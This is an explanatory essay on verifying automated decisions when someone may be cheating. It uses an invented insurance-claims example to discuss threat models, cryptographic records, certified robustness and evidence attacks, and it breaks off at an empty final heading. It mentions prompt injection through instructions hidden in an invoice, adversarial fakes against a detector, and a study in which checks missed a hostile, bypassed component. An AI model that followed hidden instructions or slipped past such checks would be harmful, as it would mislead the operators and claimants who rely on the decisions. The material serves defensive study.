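# Verifying automated decisions when someone may be cheating: threat models, manipulated evidence, records, reproducibility and audits

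## The parts of an automated decision and what it means to verify one

An automated decision is a decision about a person or organisation that software makes, or that a human makes by relying on the software's output. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) lists examples such as counting votes, approving loans, picking tax returns for audit and granting visas. The software and any people who work alongside it form a decision system. The system turns submitted material into an outcome using a written rule or a model, which is a program that has derived its rule from past examples.

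Verifying an automated decision means giving someone who did not make it good grounds for believing a claim about it. People often don't state what the claim is. This matters most when somebody gains from a wrong outcome, because that person will try to defeat the check.

### A water-damage claim

A homeowner finds a brown stain on the ceiling and sends the home insurer a photograph of it and a plumber's PDF invoice for €4,200. The insurer's model scores the photograph from 0 to 1 for signs of a sudden leak, because the policy does not cover slow seepage. The insurer automatically pays claims with a score of at least 0.80 and an invoice under €5,000. It refuses claims with lower scores and sends larger invoices to a human adjuster. The insurer runs the model on machines rented from a cloud company, the software logs each decision, and a regulator may examine the log.

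The homeowner is the submitter here, the party that supplies the evidence and gains from a favourable decision. The insurer is the operator, which runs the system and is responsible for its decisions. The cloud company is the compute provider, and the regulator is the auditor.

This insurer is invented, but the law and guidance described here are real. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) works to make national supervision of insurers more consistent across the EU. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) lists faster, automated claims handling among the benefits of AI and holds insurers responsible for the AI systems they use, even when an outside firm supplied them. The EU's AI Act classifies insurance models as high-risk when they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A model for home claims seems to fall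 outside that class and under ordinary insurance law, which the Opinion interprets.

### Four parts that can go bad separately

The evidence is the photograph and the invoice. The homeowner might photograph a neighbour's ceiling, or turn €1,200 into €4,200 in the PDF.

The rule or model is the scoring program plus the two limits, 0.80 and €5,000. An employee could lower the score limit for a friend's claim, or the insurer could switch to a stricter model without telling anyone.

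The computation is running that model on that evidence. A cloud company that charges per claim might save money by running a smaller model and returning its score. If the model makes random choices, the insurer can rerun it until it gets the answer it wants. Kroll and colleagues describe this trick and note that a computer can make thousands or millions of attempts in minutes.

The record is what the insurer stores after the decision: the inputs, the model version, the output, the time and who was responsible. Someone can edit it later, for example when a complaint arrives.

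*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) divides the process differently, into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, in order to hold organisations to account for everything from buying a system to disclosing its logs. That division is better for asking whether the insurer should have bought the model at all. The split into evidence, rule, computation and record covers a single claim from upload to log entry, and it is useful because different people handle different parts.

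It also follows the points where the data stops being visible. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) treat a decision as a pipeline of data that may run through several organisations, and observe that visibility usually ends once data crosses a technical or organisational boundary. The insurer cannot see what happened before the upload or inside the cloud company's machines, and the regulator sees only what the insurer hands over.

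### Four things "verified" can mean

When an insurer calls a decision verified, it may mean any of four things: the evidence is genuine, the insurer applied its stated rule, the record has not been altered since the software wrote it, or the decision was right, meaning the homeowner got what the policy owed.

People can easily mistake a good answer to one question for a good answer to the others. In each case below, exactly one answer is bad.

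| What happened | Evidence genuine? | Stated rule applied? | Record unaltered? | Decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The homeowner lost the plumber's invoice and forged a copy for the true amount; the insurer paid | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cloud company ran a cheaper model, which happened to give the same, correct answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The insurer paid the right sum but late, and an employee later backdated the log entry | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
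| The model gave a genuine photograph of a burst-pipe stain 0.74, and the insurer refused | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

So none of the four answers can be inferred from the other three. Ordinary fraud usually causes two failures at once. A staged photograph of a leak that never happened makes the evidence false and the payment wrong but leaves the rule and the record in order, so a regulator who checked only the rule and the record would find nothing wrong with the claim.

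Much of the technical literature is about whether the operator applied its rule. Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for decisions made "under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". They argue that publishing a rule does not establish procedural regularity, because a person who reads it can still wonder whether it was applied in their own case. They also say that a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or sensible. Such a proof would therefore not resolve the complaint of the homeowner with the 0.74 score.

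Legal review often leaves out the outcome too. Cobbe and colleagues explain that English courts reviewing public bodies' decisions mostly ask whether the process was correct rather than whether the result was. Checking the process does include some checking of the evidence, because a public body may not rely on factually inaccurate information.

An unaltered record can still be false. In the cheaper-model case, the log names the model that the insurer believed it was running. That entry was false when the software wrote it, and nobody has changed it since. Kroll and colleagues point out more generally that disclosed logs aren't guaranteed to reflect what the program did unless an outsider can also see the code, the inputs and the whole environment in which it ran.

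### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools turn up in nearly every mechanism for checking decisions.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a feasible way to find two. If the insurer hashes the invoice on arrival, anyone can hash the PDF a year later and compare the two hashes to see whether it is the same file. Saving the photograph again at lower quality changes its hash, even if the picture looks identical. The check is useless if the person who edits the PDF can also edit the stored hash.

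A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The plumber keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching number, the public key. The plumber's software computes a signature from the private key and the invoice's hash. Anyone can test that signature with the public key, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one that passes. If the homeowner changes €1,200 to €4,200, the test fails. A passing test shows that someone with the plumber's key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the work was done, because a plumber who agrees to bill for imaginary work can sign that invoice too. Kroll and colleagues mention that signatures can also cover programs: a trusted body signs a statement that it has checked the program with a given hash, so that users can confirm they are running the same one.

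A commitment fixes a piece of data now and keeps it secret until later. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document in a third party's keeping. Suppose the insurer does not want claimants to know the 0.80 limit, but wants to be able to show in December that it had settled on it by March. In March it picks a long random number r, computes

c = H(r, 0.80)

where H is a hash function, and prints c in a newspaper. In December it gives the regulator r and 0.80, and the regulator recomputes the hash and compares. The insurer cannot now claim that the limit was 0.90, because that would take a second input with the same hash. The random number, or salt, protects the secret in the meantime. Without it, anyone could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one gives c.

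The insurer could still refuse to reveal r, or could have printed a string that doesn't commit to any value. The regulator would then know that something was wrong but not what, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might punish the refusal and assume the worst about the contents. Even if the insurer does open c, this proves only that it had written down 0.80 by March, not that the software used 0.80 on the homeowner's claim.

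### Reproducible and auditable decisions

A decision is reproducible if an independent party can obtain the same decision again. It is auditable if an independent party can establish what the system decided, on what evidence and by which rule. People tend to ask for both together, but an operator can supply either without the other.

The regulator might receive a photograph, an invoice and a copy of the model, run the model and get the same refusal. The decision is then reproducible, but if nothing ties those files to what the homeowner uploaded in March, the insurer may have picked a worse photograph to produce the refusal it needs to defend. In the opposite case, the regulator has trustworthy records of the upload, the model version and the outcome, but the model makes random choices and scores the same photograph 0.78 on one run and 0.82 on the next. The regulator can establish what happened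 but cannot reproduce it by running the model again.

The records an operator has to keep depend on which of these it wants to offer. EIOPA asks insurers to record training data, testing data and modelling methods for reproducibility and traceability. Those records would help a regulator rebuild the model, but they would not show what inputs it received on a particular day. For each decision, Cobbe and colleagues ask for a record of the inputs and outputs, times, software versions and what any staff did. They insist that records show what actually happened, because daily practice drifts away from written procedure.

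### Accidents and cheating

The software failures that Kroll and colleagues cite include two that are superficially similar, one accidental and one deliberate. A radiation therapy machine was used on patients on the strength of its maker's claims, and a subtle bug then caused six accidents and three deaths. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. More testing might well have exposed the radiation bug, but Volkswagen's engines would have kept passing emissions tests of the same kind.

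The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the act behind a misstatement was intentional. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) warns that procedures effective at detecting error may not be effective at detecting fraud, and that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error. Fraud by management is harder to detect than fraud by employees because managers can often manipulate the accounting records or override controls that would catch others. The home insurer is in the same position as management, because it writes the log that the regulator will examine. EIOPA asks that AI systems withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs, but that wording leaves out the insurer itself.

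Cheating also makes a measured error rate a less reliable guide to future errors. Suppose the insurer tests a detector for faked photographs on 1,000 known fakes. It accepts 10 as real, a false acceptance rate of 1%, and all 10 were taken in near darkness. If future fakes came in the same mix, the insurer could expect to miss about 1% of them. But a cheat who hears about the weakness will switch off the light before taking the picture, and will get through nearly every time.

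Let e(x) be the chance that the detector passes a fake x. The trial estimates the average of e(x) over the fakes in the test set. A cheat chooses x, so the number that matters is the largest e(x) among the fakes the cheat can make. In this example the average is 0.01 and the largest value is close to 1.

The cheat does not need to know about the darkness. If each new fake had an independent 1% chance of passing, someone who sent in 100 of them would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Those attempts take little effort when an online form lets people try again after a refusal, and whoever finds a picture that works can tell others.

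Keeping the detector's workings secret slows this down. Kroll and colleagues give the same reason for a tax authority not to publish the signs of evasion it looks for: evaders would adjust their returns, and the signs would become less useful. But secrecy gives little protection against an employee who can look up how the detector works. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence of safety until the insurer also states which fakes a cheat can make, how many attempts the form allows and whether the cheat may have help inside the company. Security engineers call such a statement a threat model.

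## Threat models: who may cheat, how, and what is trusted

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. It also lists what its writer trusts and which attacks it leaves out. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences of machine-learning models, says a threat model usually covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats it as part of the defence. When several organisations share a system, the threat model also needs to include the trust assumptions and excluded attacks, because the homeowner, the insurer and the regulator don't all trust the same people.

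### The parts of a threat model

Suppose the home insurer wants to protect its claims form against a dishonest policyholder.

The adversary is a policyholder acting alone who wants to collect money for a leak that never happened, so false acceptance is the error to worry about. Someone with a grudge against the policyholder might instead tamper with a genuine photograph so that the insurer refuses it, and a stricter fake detector would make that attack easier.

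*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its defences, and has a copy of the training data. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. A grey-box attacker knows some of the details, as a former employee of the insurer might.

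Capability covers what the policyholder can change, by how much and how often. Here, the policyholder can edit a photograph, stage one or use someone else's, and has three attempts before the form locks, but cannot change the model or the log.

The insurer also trusts, without checking, that only the plumber holds the plumber's private key and that the cloud company runs the right model. If either assumption is false, any conclusion that depends on it may be false too.

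Exclusions are attacks that the insurer thinks are possible but has decided not to address in the threat model. For example, it might exclude policyholders bribing adjusters because a separate fraud team handles bribery. A reader who knows about the exclusion can ask that team what it does.

### Five adversaries and the checks they call for

A cheating homeowner, the submitter, controls only the photograph and the invoice. The insurer needs to know where those files came from, which the plumber's signature partly establishes. Running the model again won't help, because the fake will get the same score. If a language model reads the invoice, the homeowner may also hide instructions to the model in the text, an attack called prompt injection.

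An insurer that wants to refuse valid claims is much more powerful, because it controls the rule, the log and the stored copy of the photograph. Its own log is therefore weak evidence in its favour. The homeowner needs something the insurer issued before the dispute began, such as a signed receipt with the photograph's hash and the time of upload. The receipt would expose a later swap of the photograph, and a published commitment to the 0.80 limit would expose a later change to the rule.

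The cloud company, or compute provider, gains by running a cheaper model. It has no reason to fake evidence such as photographs, so checking an invoice's signature won't catch its cheating. The insurer can rerun some claims on its own machines and compare the scores, as long as the cloud company can't predict which claims the insurer will pick. The insurer can also ask for a cryptographic proof of the computation, or for attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. Relying on attestation also means assuming that the cloud company hasn't compromised the hardware through a physical attack, which it might attempt because the machines are in its building.

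An employee with access to the records may want to hide a friend's claim months after the insurer paid it. By then the insurer has already applied the rule to the evidence, so only the log is at risk. Storing the log's hash with another department is enough to detect a change if that department is honest. It is not enough if the insurer as a whole may cheat, because management controls both departments.

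The regulator's inspector may take a bribe to report that everything is in order. All the checks above end with someone comparing two values and reporting the result, so a lying inspector can defeat any of them. The remedy is to let more people make the comparison, for instance by publishing the hashes so that homeowners and journalists can check their own claims. A hash reveals little about a photograph, but checking the decision itself requires the evidence, and other people's claims are private. It is therefore often more practical to add a second inspector whom the insurer did not choose.

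A threat model should also specify who may work together. Rerunning claims catches a cloud company that cheats alone, but not one that learns from someone at the insurer which claims will be rerun. Similarly, the signature check can't catch a homeowner's false claim if the plumber bills for work that was never done.

### A score that cannot flip

Sometimes a threat model is precise enough for a proof. Say the insurer's model reduces a photograph to three inputs between 0 and 1: how wet the stain looks (a), how sharp its edge is (b) and how much mould there is (m). Mould suggests slow seepage, so it counts against the claim:

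s = 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.2m

The constant 0.2 makes the score run from 0 to 1. A claim with a = 0.9, b = 0.9 and m = 0.2 scores 0.88, which is 0.08 above the limit, and the insurer pays.

Now suppose the homeowner may have touched up the photograph, but could shift each input by at most 0.05. In the worst case, the honest photograph had less wetness (0.85), a softer edge (0.85) and more mould (0.25). The edits would then have raised the score by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for wetness, 0.015 for the edge and 0.010 for mould, a total of 0.05. The honest photograph would therefore have scored at least 0.83, and the insurer would have paid anyway. For any weighted sum, the most the score can change is the permitted shift multiplied by the sum of the weights, with any minus signs removed.

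This covers every method of touching up a photograph that stays within the bound, including methods nobody has thought of yet. It does not cover every claim, because a photograph that scored 0.84 could be a touched-up version of one that scored 0.79, which the insurer would have refused.

Suppose instead that the homeowner can replace one input entirely. Changing the wetness from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.5. If the honest wetness in this claim was 0, the honest score was 0.43. If the homeowner replaced only the edge value or only the mould value, the honest score could have been 0.61 or 0.72 respectively. Replacing any one of the three inputs would therefore be enough to turn a refusal into a payment.

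The formula, the limit and the photograph are the same in both cases, but changing one line of the threat model removed the guarantee. Somebody therefore has to justify the 0.05. It might fairly describe what image compression does to the inputs, which the insurer could measure. But it poorly describes what a homeowner can do by photographing the neighbour's ceiling, because that replaces all three inputs at once.

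### Certified robustness of neural networks

A real photograph model would be a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the homeowner would change pixels rather than wetness scores. Researchers can still attempt the same kind of proof, showing that the network gives the same answer for every image within a stated distance of a chosen one. This is called certified robustness, or local robustness in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The distance is usually a limit on how far each colour value may move. A limit of 2/255 lets each value move by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

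The simplest method, interval bound propagation, repeats the insurer's arithmetic layer by layer. Each layer computes weighted sums. To find the highest possible value of a sum, the verifier uses the upper end of an input's range if its weight is positive and the lower end if its weight is negative. It does the reverse for the lowest value and passes both numbers to the next layer.

The ranges soon become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds them. The x₂ terms cancel, so the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. But interval propagation keeps only the range of each intermediate result, −2 to 2, so it gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs.

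All of these methods are sound, meaning they never certify a false property if the software works correctly. They are also incomplete, so they return "unknown" when the range is too wide to decide. A complete verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common component that turns negative numbers into zero. The running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case.

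*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that a failed attack does not show that a model is robust, since the search may have missed an image that would fool it. For the insurer, a thousand failed attempts by a hired tester are therefore weaker evidence than a certificate, though the tester can try many more kinds of change than a certificate covers.

An annual competition gives some idea of how large a network verifiers can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But the entrants vote on which sets of problems go into the main track, and the people who propose the problems adapt them to what verifiers can read, so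 the result is weak evidence of how verifiers would do on a network that an insurer might buy.

The networks used to test verifiers vary widely in size. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters, on problems that range from changing a single pixel to changing the entire image. It also lists two vision transformers, which use the architecture behind today's language models. Because transformers are hard to verify, the proposers had cut these down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and even then allowed each colour value to move by only 1/255. So the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can do.

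Ladner and colleagues also give results for six networks trained to make proofs easier. For each network, the winning program had 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small images.

| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proven robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
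| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

These runs don't show which of the two networks resists attack better at 2/255. The wider network looks less robust, but the verifier left more of its images undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

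Memory is another limit. The weights of one very wide layer in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments took up about 4 gigabytes before verification began. Dividing the calculation between two graphics processors nearly halved peak memory, but on a six-layer network it loosened the bounds by several hundred units. Dividing only the stored weights reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged.

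The set of permitted changes matters more to the insurer than any of this. The competition's benchmark on camera movement is less relevant to the homeowner than it sounds, because the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark concerns reworded sentences. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier that takes the list as input. The verifier proves that the classifier's result holds within a box drawn around the lists for rewordings the researchers generated. A claim worded another way may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

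A certificate has its own trust assumptions. The verifier is software and can make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one answer from the winner that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and 94 from the program in fourth place. As a longer-term goal, they want verifiers to output proofs that others can check. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round. The organisers fixed the software version and the machine used to judge counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could still be judged differently on another setup.

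### Why a claim without a threat model cannot be tested

Suppose the insurer announces only that its fake detector is "secure". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contains a short argument against announcements of this kind. The guide holds that, without a threat model, proposals for defences are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

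1. A claim is testable only if someone can describe in advance a result that would contradict it.
2. "The detector is secure" means that certain people, using certain means, cannot get a fake past it.
3. If the insurer names neither the people nor the means, nobody can say in advance which successful fakes would contradict the claim.
4. The insurer can then dismiss every successful fake as unfair, in which case nothing contradicts the claim. Or it can accept every means as fair, including bribing the employee who runs the detector, in which case the claim is false before anyone tests it.
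5. So no test can tell us whether the claim is true.

Most of the disagreement will be about the third premise, because context often supplies a threat model that nobody wrote down. People who buy a front-door lock know that it should stop a burglar with hand tools but not a demolition crew. That seems right for familiar products, where the argument has less force. But there is no common understanding of whether a claims detector should withstand a hundred attempts by the same person, or an attacker who used to work for the insurer. After a fake gets through, the insurer and its critics also have opposite motives when they decide what the detector was supposed to stop.

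The argument shows only that the word "secure" gives an outsider nothing definite to check. The detector might still stop nearly all fakes.

Formal proofs have the same dependence, but it is more visible. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) describes a security proof as a guarantee that specific properties hold within a specific model of the software, under specific assumptions. In the insurer's proof about the 0.88 claim, the property is that the decision does not flip, the model is the formula, and the assumption is the 0.05.

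### Incomplete lists, adapting attackers and convenient exclusions

Nobody can list every trick an attacker might use. This is a serious problem for a threat model that consists of a list of tricks, such as "copied photographs and edited invoices", but less serious for one that limits the attacker's powers. The insurer proved that a shift of 0.05 was harmless without having to imagine any particular way of touching up a photograph.

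The same complaint applies to the threat model itself, because the insurer may have got the cheater's powers wrong. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) compares security claims with scientific theories. Tests can show that a system is insecure but never that it is permanently secure, because the model of the attack may later need refining. Every security claim therefore has a lifetime. The insurer's arithmetic will still be correct in ten years, but its assumption about what homeowners can do to a photograph may fail when a better editing app comes out. It would be sensible for the insurer to date its threat model and say what news would prompt a revision.

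Attackers also adapt. A worst-case bound accounts for this among the attacks it covers, because it is calculated for the most effective of them, but a measured error rate does not. An attacker who can't succeed with any of those attacks will try others. If touching up photographs stops working, a dishonest homeowner may stage one or find a plumber willing to sign a false statement. The insurer should expect a good defence to shift some of the cheating to other methods, so a fall in touched-up photographs doesn't by itself show that fraud has fallen.

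The worry that people choose exclusions for their own convenience is harder to answer. An insurer that writes its own threat model can leave itself out, and EIOPA's wording about unauthorised third parties would let it do so. Yet every threat model has to exclude something, and some exclusions have good reasons. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies have no immediate need for models that resist small malicious changes to their inputs, because such attacks are unlikely or because defences other than machine learning would stop them more cheaply.

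They argue that a robust model usually makes more ordinary mistakes, so it is worth using only if it prevents enough successful attacks to make up for them. Their calculation assumes that attacks always fool the normal model, that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on ordinary cases, and that all errors are equally harmful. If the normal model has accuracy A on ordinary cases and a fraction p of all cases are attacks, the company can accept a drop in accuracy of up to A × p. With A = 95% and p = 1%, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

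The result depends heavily on the costs. If a successful fraud costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, accuracy can fall to about 86% under the same equation. Raff and colleagues say that unequal costs can make robust models worthwhile, and that a fraud model facing customers is a likelier target than an internal tool. Their equation also takes p as given. For a claims form, p may rise once people learn of a trick, so last year's 1% is a weak reason to leave the attack out.

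For any attack that a threat model excludes, a reader can ask who gains from the exclusion and who deals with the attack instead. Both questions have answers when bribery is excluded because the fraud team handles it. But there is no good answer when the model assumes that the insurer keeps honest records and the claimant is accusing the insurer. In that dispute, the regulator or someone else who doesn't stand to gain should write the threat model.

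### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret rules

The part of a threat model that covers what a cheater knows raises the question of whether the insurer should keep its rule secret. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy has everything except the key, a short secret that the users can easily change. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, and it is standard advice in cryptography.

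The reasons apply fairly well to other systems. Designs leak through former employees and suppliers, and others can work them out by trial and error. Replacing a leaked key takes minutes, while replacing a leaked design can take years. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find faults before an attacker uses them.

Trial and error would quickly reveal the insurer's secret formula, which has four unknown numbers, a constant and three weights. If the form shows the score, a homeowner who can control the three inputs can work out all four numbers from four well-chosen photographs. If the form shows only "paid" or "refused", the homeowner can still find how wet a stain must look, to within 0.01, in seven tries by halving the range each time. Hiding the score and limiting the number of attempts would protect the formula better than just keeping it unpublished.

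But a decision rule, unlike a cipher, has no separate key that stays secret once the weights are known. The formula measures wetness, edges and mould, which usually accompany a burst pipe but which a cheat can imitate. Someone who learns the weights knows to splash water on an old stain before working on its edge. This is the best argument for secrecy, and Kroll and colleagues make it for tax authorities.

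The case for secrecy applies only to signs that are easy to fake. The insurer could announce that it checks the plumber's signature without helping anyone forge one, since the plumber's private key stays secret. It could also announce that it will send an adjuster to some homes at random, and keep only the choice of homes secret. Both approaches follow Kerckhoffs's advice to make the rule public and rely on a small secret that can be changed. A certificate of robustness doesn't need secrecy either, because it holds even against attackers who know every weight in the model.

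Secrecy also helps a dishonest insurer. If nobody outside knows the limit, the insurer can raise it from 0.80 to 0.90 for a week and save money. The insurer can reduce this conflict by publishing a commitment to the limit and opening it only to the regulator. Claimants then have to trust the regulator, so the case for secrecy gets weaker as collusion between the regulator and the insurer becomes a greater concern.

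### Four attacks on an investment agent

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) applies a threat model to a complete decision system and records which checks still pass under attack. The system is an automated investor, with no language model, that Alzahrani built for the study and ran in a simulated market. Each month it divides its money among ten assets. A detector estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, and a controller chooses settings. A generator then produces 512 scenarios for the coming returns. A gate accepts the scenarios or sends them back, based on how earlier scenarios compared with the losses that followed. An optimiser then picks the portfolio.

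In this threat model, the detector, controller and generator may be wrong or hostile. The validator is trusted, and it enforces hard limits on each asset's share of the portfolio (at most 25%) and on how much the portfolio can change in a month. Alzahrani ran four attacks, each on five simulated histories. In the table, the Sharpe ratio is average return divided by volatility, and the drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

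| Attack | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 10.5% |
| Random controller settings | 0.50 | 12.4% |
| Reversed market estimate | 0.52 | 10.4% |
| Gate bypassed | 0.55 | 9.9% |
| Controller maximises trading | 0.83 | 16.7% |

Every decision passed two checks: the portfolio stayed within the limits, and the optimiser left a complete record of its calculation. A comparison agent that chose portfolios directly broke a limit in all 345 of its decisions, so it was possible to fail the limits check.

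Neither check indicated that the gate was off, and neither did the results, since the drawdown was the lowest in the table. The limits check tests the size of each holding, so a foolish portfolio can pass it. The record shows how the optimiser reached its answer, but not whether the scenarios it received were any good. It also covers only the optimiser's output, which the system trims and rescales before trading. The insurer could be in the same position if its fake detector were switched off, because every automatic payment would still be under €5,000 and the log would still be complete.

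The results were no better at revealing the attack. When the hostile controller maximised trading, the Sharpe ratio rose to 0.83. Anyone watching only that ratio would have thought the agent was performing better, although it was just taking more risk.

The gate's approval turned out to be weak evidence that the agent has accurately estimated its average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The gate compares that estimate with a single observed loss, which isn't enough to determine an average over rare losses. Asking for new scenarios until a set passes also favours sets that pass by luck. Alzahrani therefore marks the claim that the gate certifies good decisions as unsupported, even when the gate is running.

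That weakens the bypass experiment somewhat. If the gate certified little, it is not surprising that switching it off did little visible harm. The runs were also noisy. In a separate comparison, the agent without its verifier had a Sharpe ratio of 0.41, against 0.55 in the bypass attack, and both figures varied by about 0.29 between simulated histories. Five histories are too few to show whether the gate improves decisions. The experiment does show that the limits check and the optimiser's record carry no information about the gate, which also follows from how they work.

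Alzahrani planned a fifth attack, on the validator, but did not run it. The paper rightly lists protection against it as "not evaluated" and makes no claim about it. The exclusion is important because, in an illustrative run, the limit on monthly changes constrained about 38% of the agent's decisions at the start of a crisis. An attacker who could loosen that limit would have real influence over what the agent bought.

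## False, altered, stale and withheld evidence

The photograph or the invoice can still mislead a home insurer that applies its rule faithfully and keeps an honest log.

Hidden text in a PDF misleads only software, but the six attacks below could mislead a careful adjuster as well.

| Attack | What the homeowner does | Main counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Invents an invoice from a plumber who doesn't exist | Issuer's signature; for photographs, a signature made by the camera |
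| Alteration | Changes €1,200 to €4,200 in a real invoice | Issuer's signature |
| Stale evidence | Sends a real photograph of a leak from 2023 | Freshness check |
| Withholding | Sends a report that blames a burst pipe and keeps back one that blames slow seepage | Getting reports from a source the homeowner doesn't control |
| Flooding | Sends ten friends' letters instead of an invoice | Required document types |
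| Borrowed authority | Has a friend write up an opinion as a "Certified Damage Assessment" | Judging a document by its signer |

Fabrication and alteration put something false into a document. The other four attacks can work with genuine, unaltered documents, so an insurer that checks every signature may still pay a false claim.

### Forged and altered documents

The plumber's digital signature lets the insurer detect the altered invoice, but it helps less if the homeowner invents the plumber. The homeowner can generate a key pair in a second, call it "Murphy Plumbing" and sign an invoice that passes the signature check. The insurer therefore needs a list that links public keys to real businesses, and has to trust whoever keeps the list.

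The insurer can also check for an altered invoice by asking the plumber for a copy of the original and comparing the two. An invented invoice has no original, but the insurer can look for other traces that a real repair usually leaves, such as a bank transfer or an order for parts. This is called independent corroboration. It works only if the homeowner doesn't control the other source, so a second document from the homeowner adds little.

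### Old evidence

Security researchers call the use of stale evidence a replay attack. Signatures don't prevent it, because a plumber's signature from 2023 still passes verification today.

A trusted time stamp is an outside service's signed statement that it received a particular file's hash at a certain time. It proves that the file existed by then, which helps show that a document is old. It can't give the insurer the proof it needs that the photograph is recent, because the homeowner could get a time stamp this morning for a picture from 2023.

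The insurer can get that proof with a challenge. Its app displays a random code, which the homeowner writes on paper and photographs next to the stain. Nobody knew the code beforehand, so the picture must be new unless someone has pasted the code into an old one. Checks on attested hardware use challenges for the same reason. But the code dates only the photograph. A stain from 2023 that nobody has painted over looks much the same today, so the insurer needs other evidence, such as water-meter readings, to date the leak.

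### Missing evidence

Suppose slow seepage caused the damage, and each plumber who inspects it has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly blaming a burst pipe. If the homeowner asks five plumbers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If one does, the homeowner sends the insurer that report and throws away the others. None of the plumbers has lied, the signature is valid, and the insurer has the document it asked for, but it doesn't know how many plumbers the homeowner asked.

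A list of required documents helps only if it includes the missing document. In this case the insurer would do better to choose the plumber itself, which brings the chance of a mistaken report back down to 20%. It could also ask local plumbers for any reports on the address.

Insurers can also withhold evidence, for example by leaving out a photograph that favours the homeowner. The signed upload receipt would reveal the omission if it listed every file.

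### Many weak items, and weak items in disguise

Suppose a homeowner files an insurance claim for a burst pipe, and a friend's letter confirming it is twice as likely to arrive if the pipe burst as if it didn't. One letter then doubles the odds that the claim is genuine, and ten independent letters would multiply them by 2^10, or 1,024. But if the homeowner dictated all ten, the last nine add almost nothing, so the multiplier is still about 2. An adjuster or model that treats the letters as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence by a factor of about 500.

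The insurer can't easily tell from the letters whether the friends wrote them independently. It can avoid the question by requiring a plumber's invoice and refusing to accept letters instead, no matter how many there are. This rule disadvantages honest people who have lost a real invoice.

Requiring a certain type of document also gives the homeowner a reason to disguise a letter as that type. The homeowner can give a friend's opinion an official-looking title, a reference number and two paragraphs copied from the policy without making any false statement about the leak. The insurer should therefore judge a document's authority by who signed it or where the insurer obtained it, not by its title or tone.

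The documents in a claim sometimes conflict, as when the invoice is for a kitchen pipe and the photograph shows a bathroom. A model that combines everything into one score may hide the conflict, so it is safer to send such claims to an adjuster. This works only against careless cheats, because others will leave out the document that doesn't fit.

### The Venergy case

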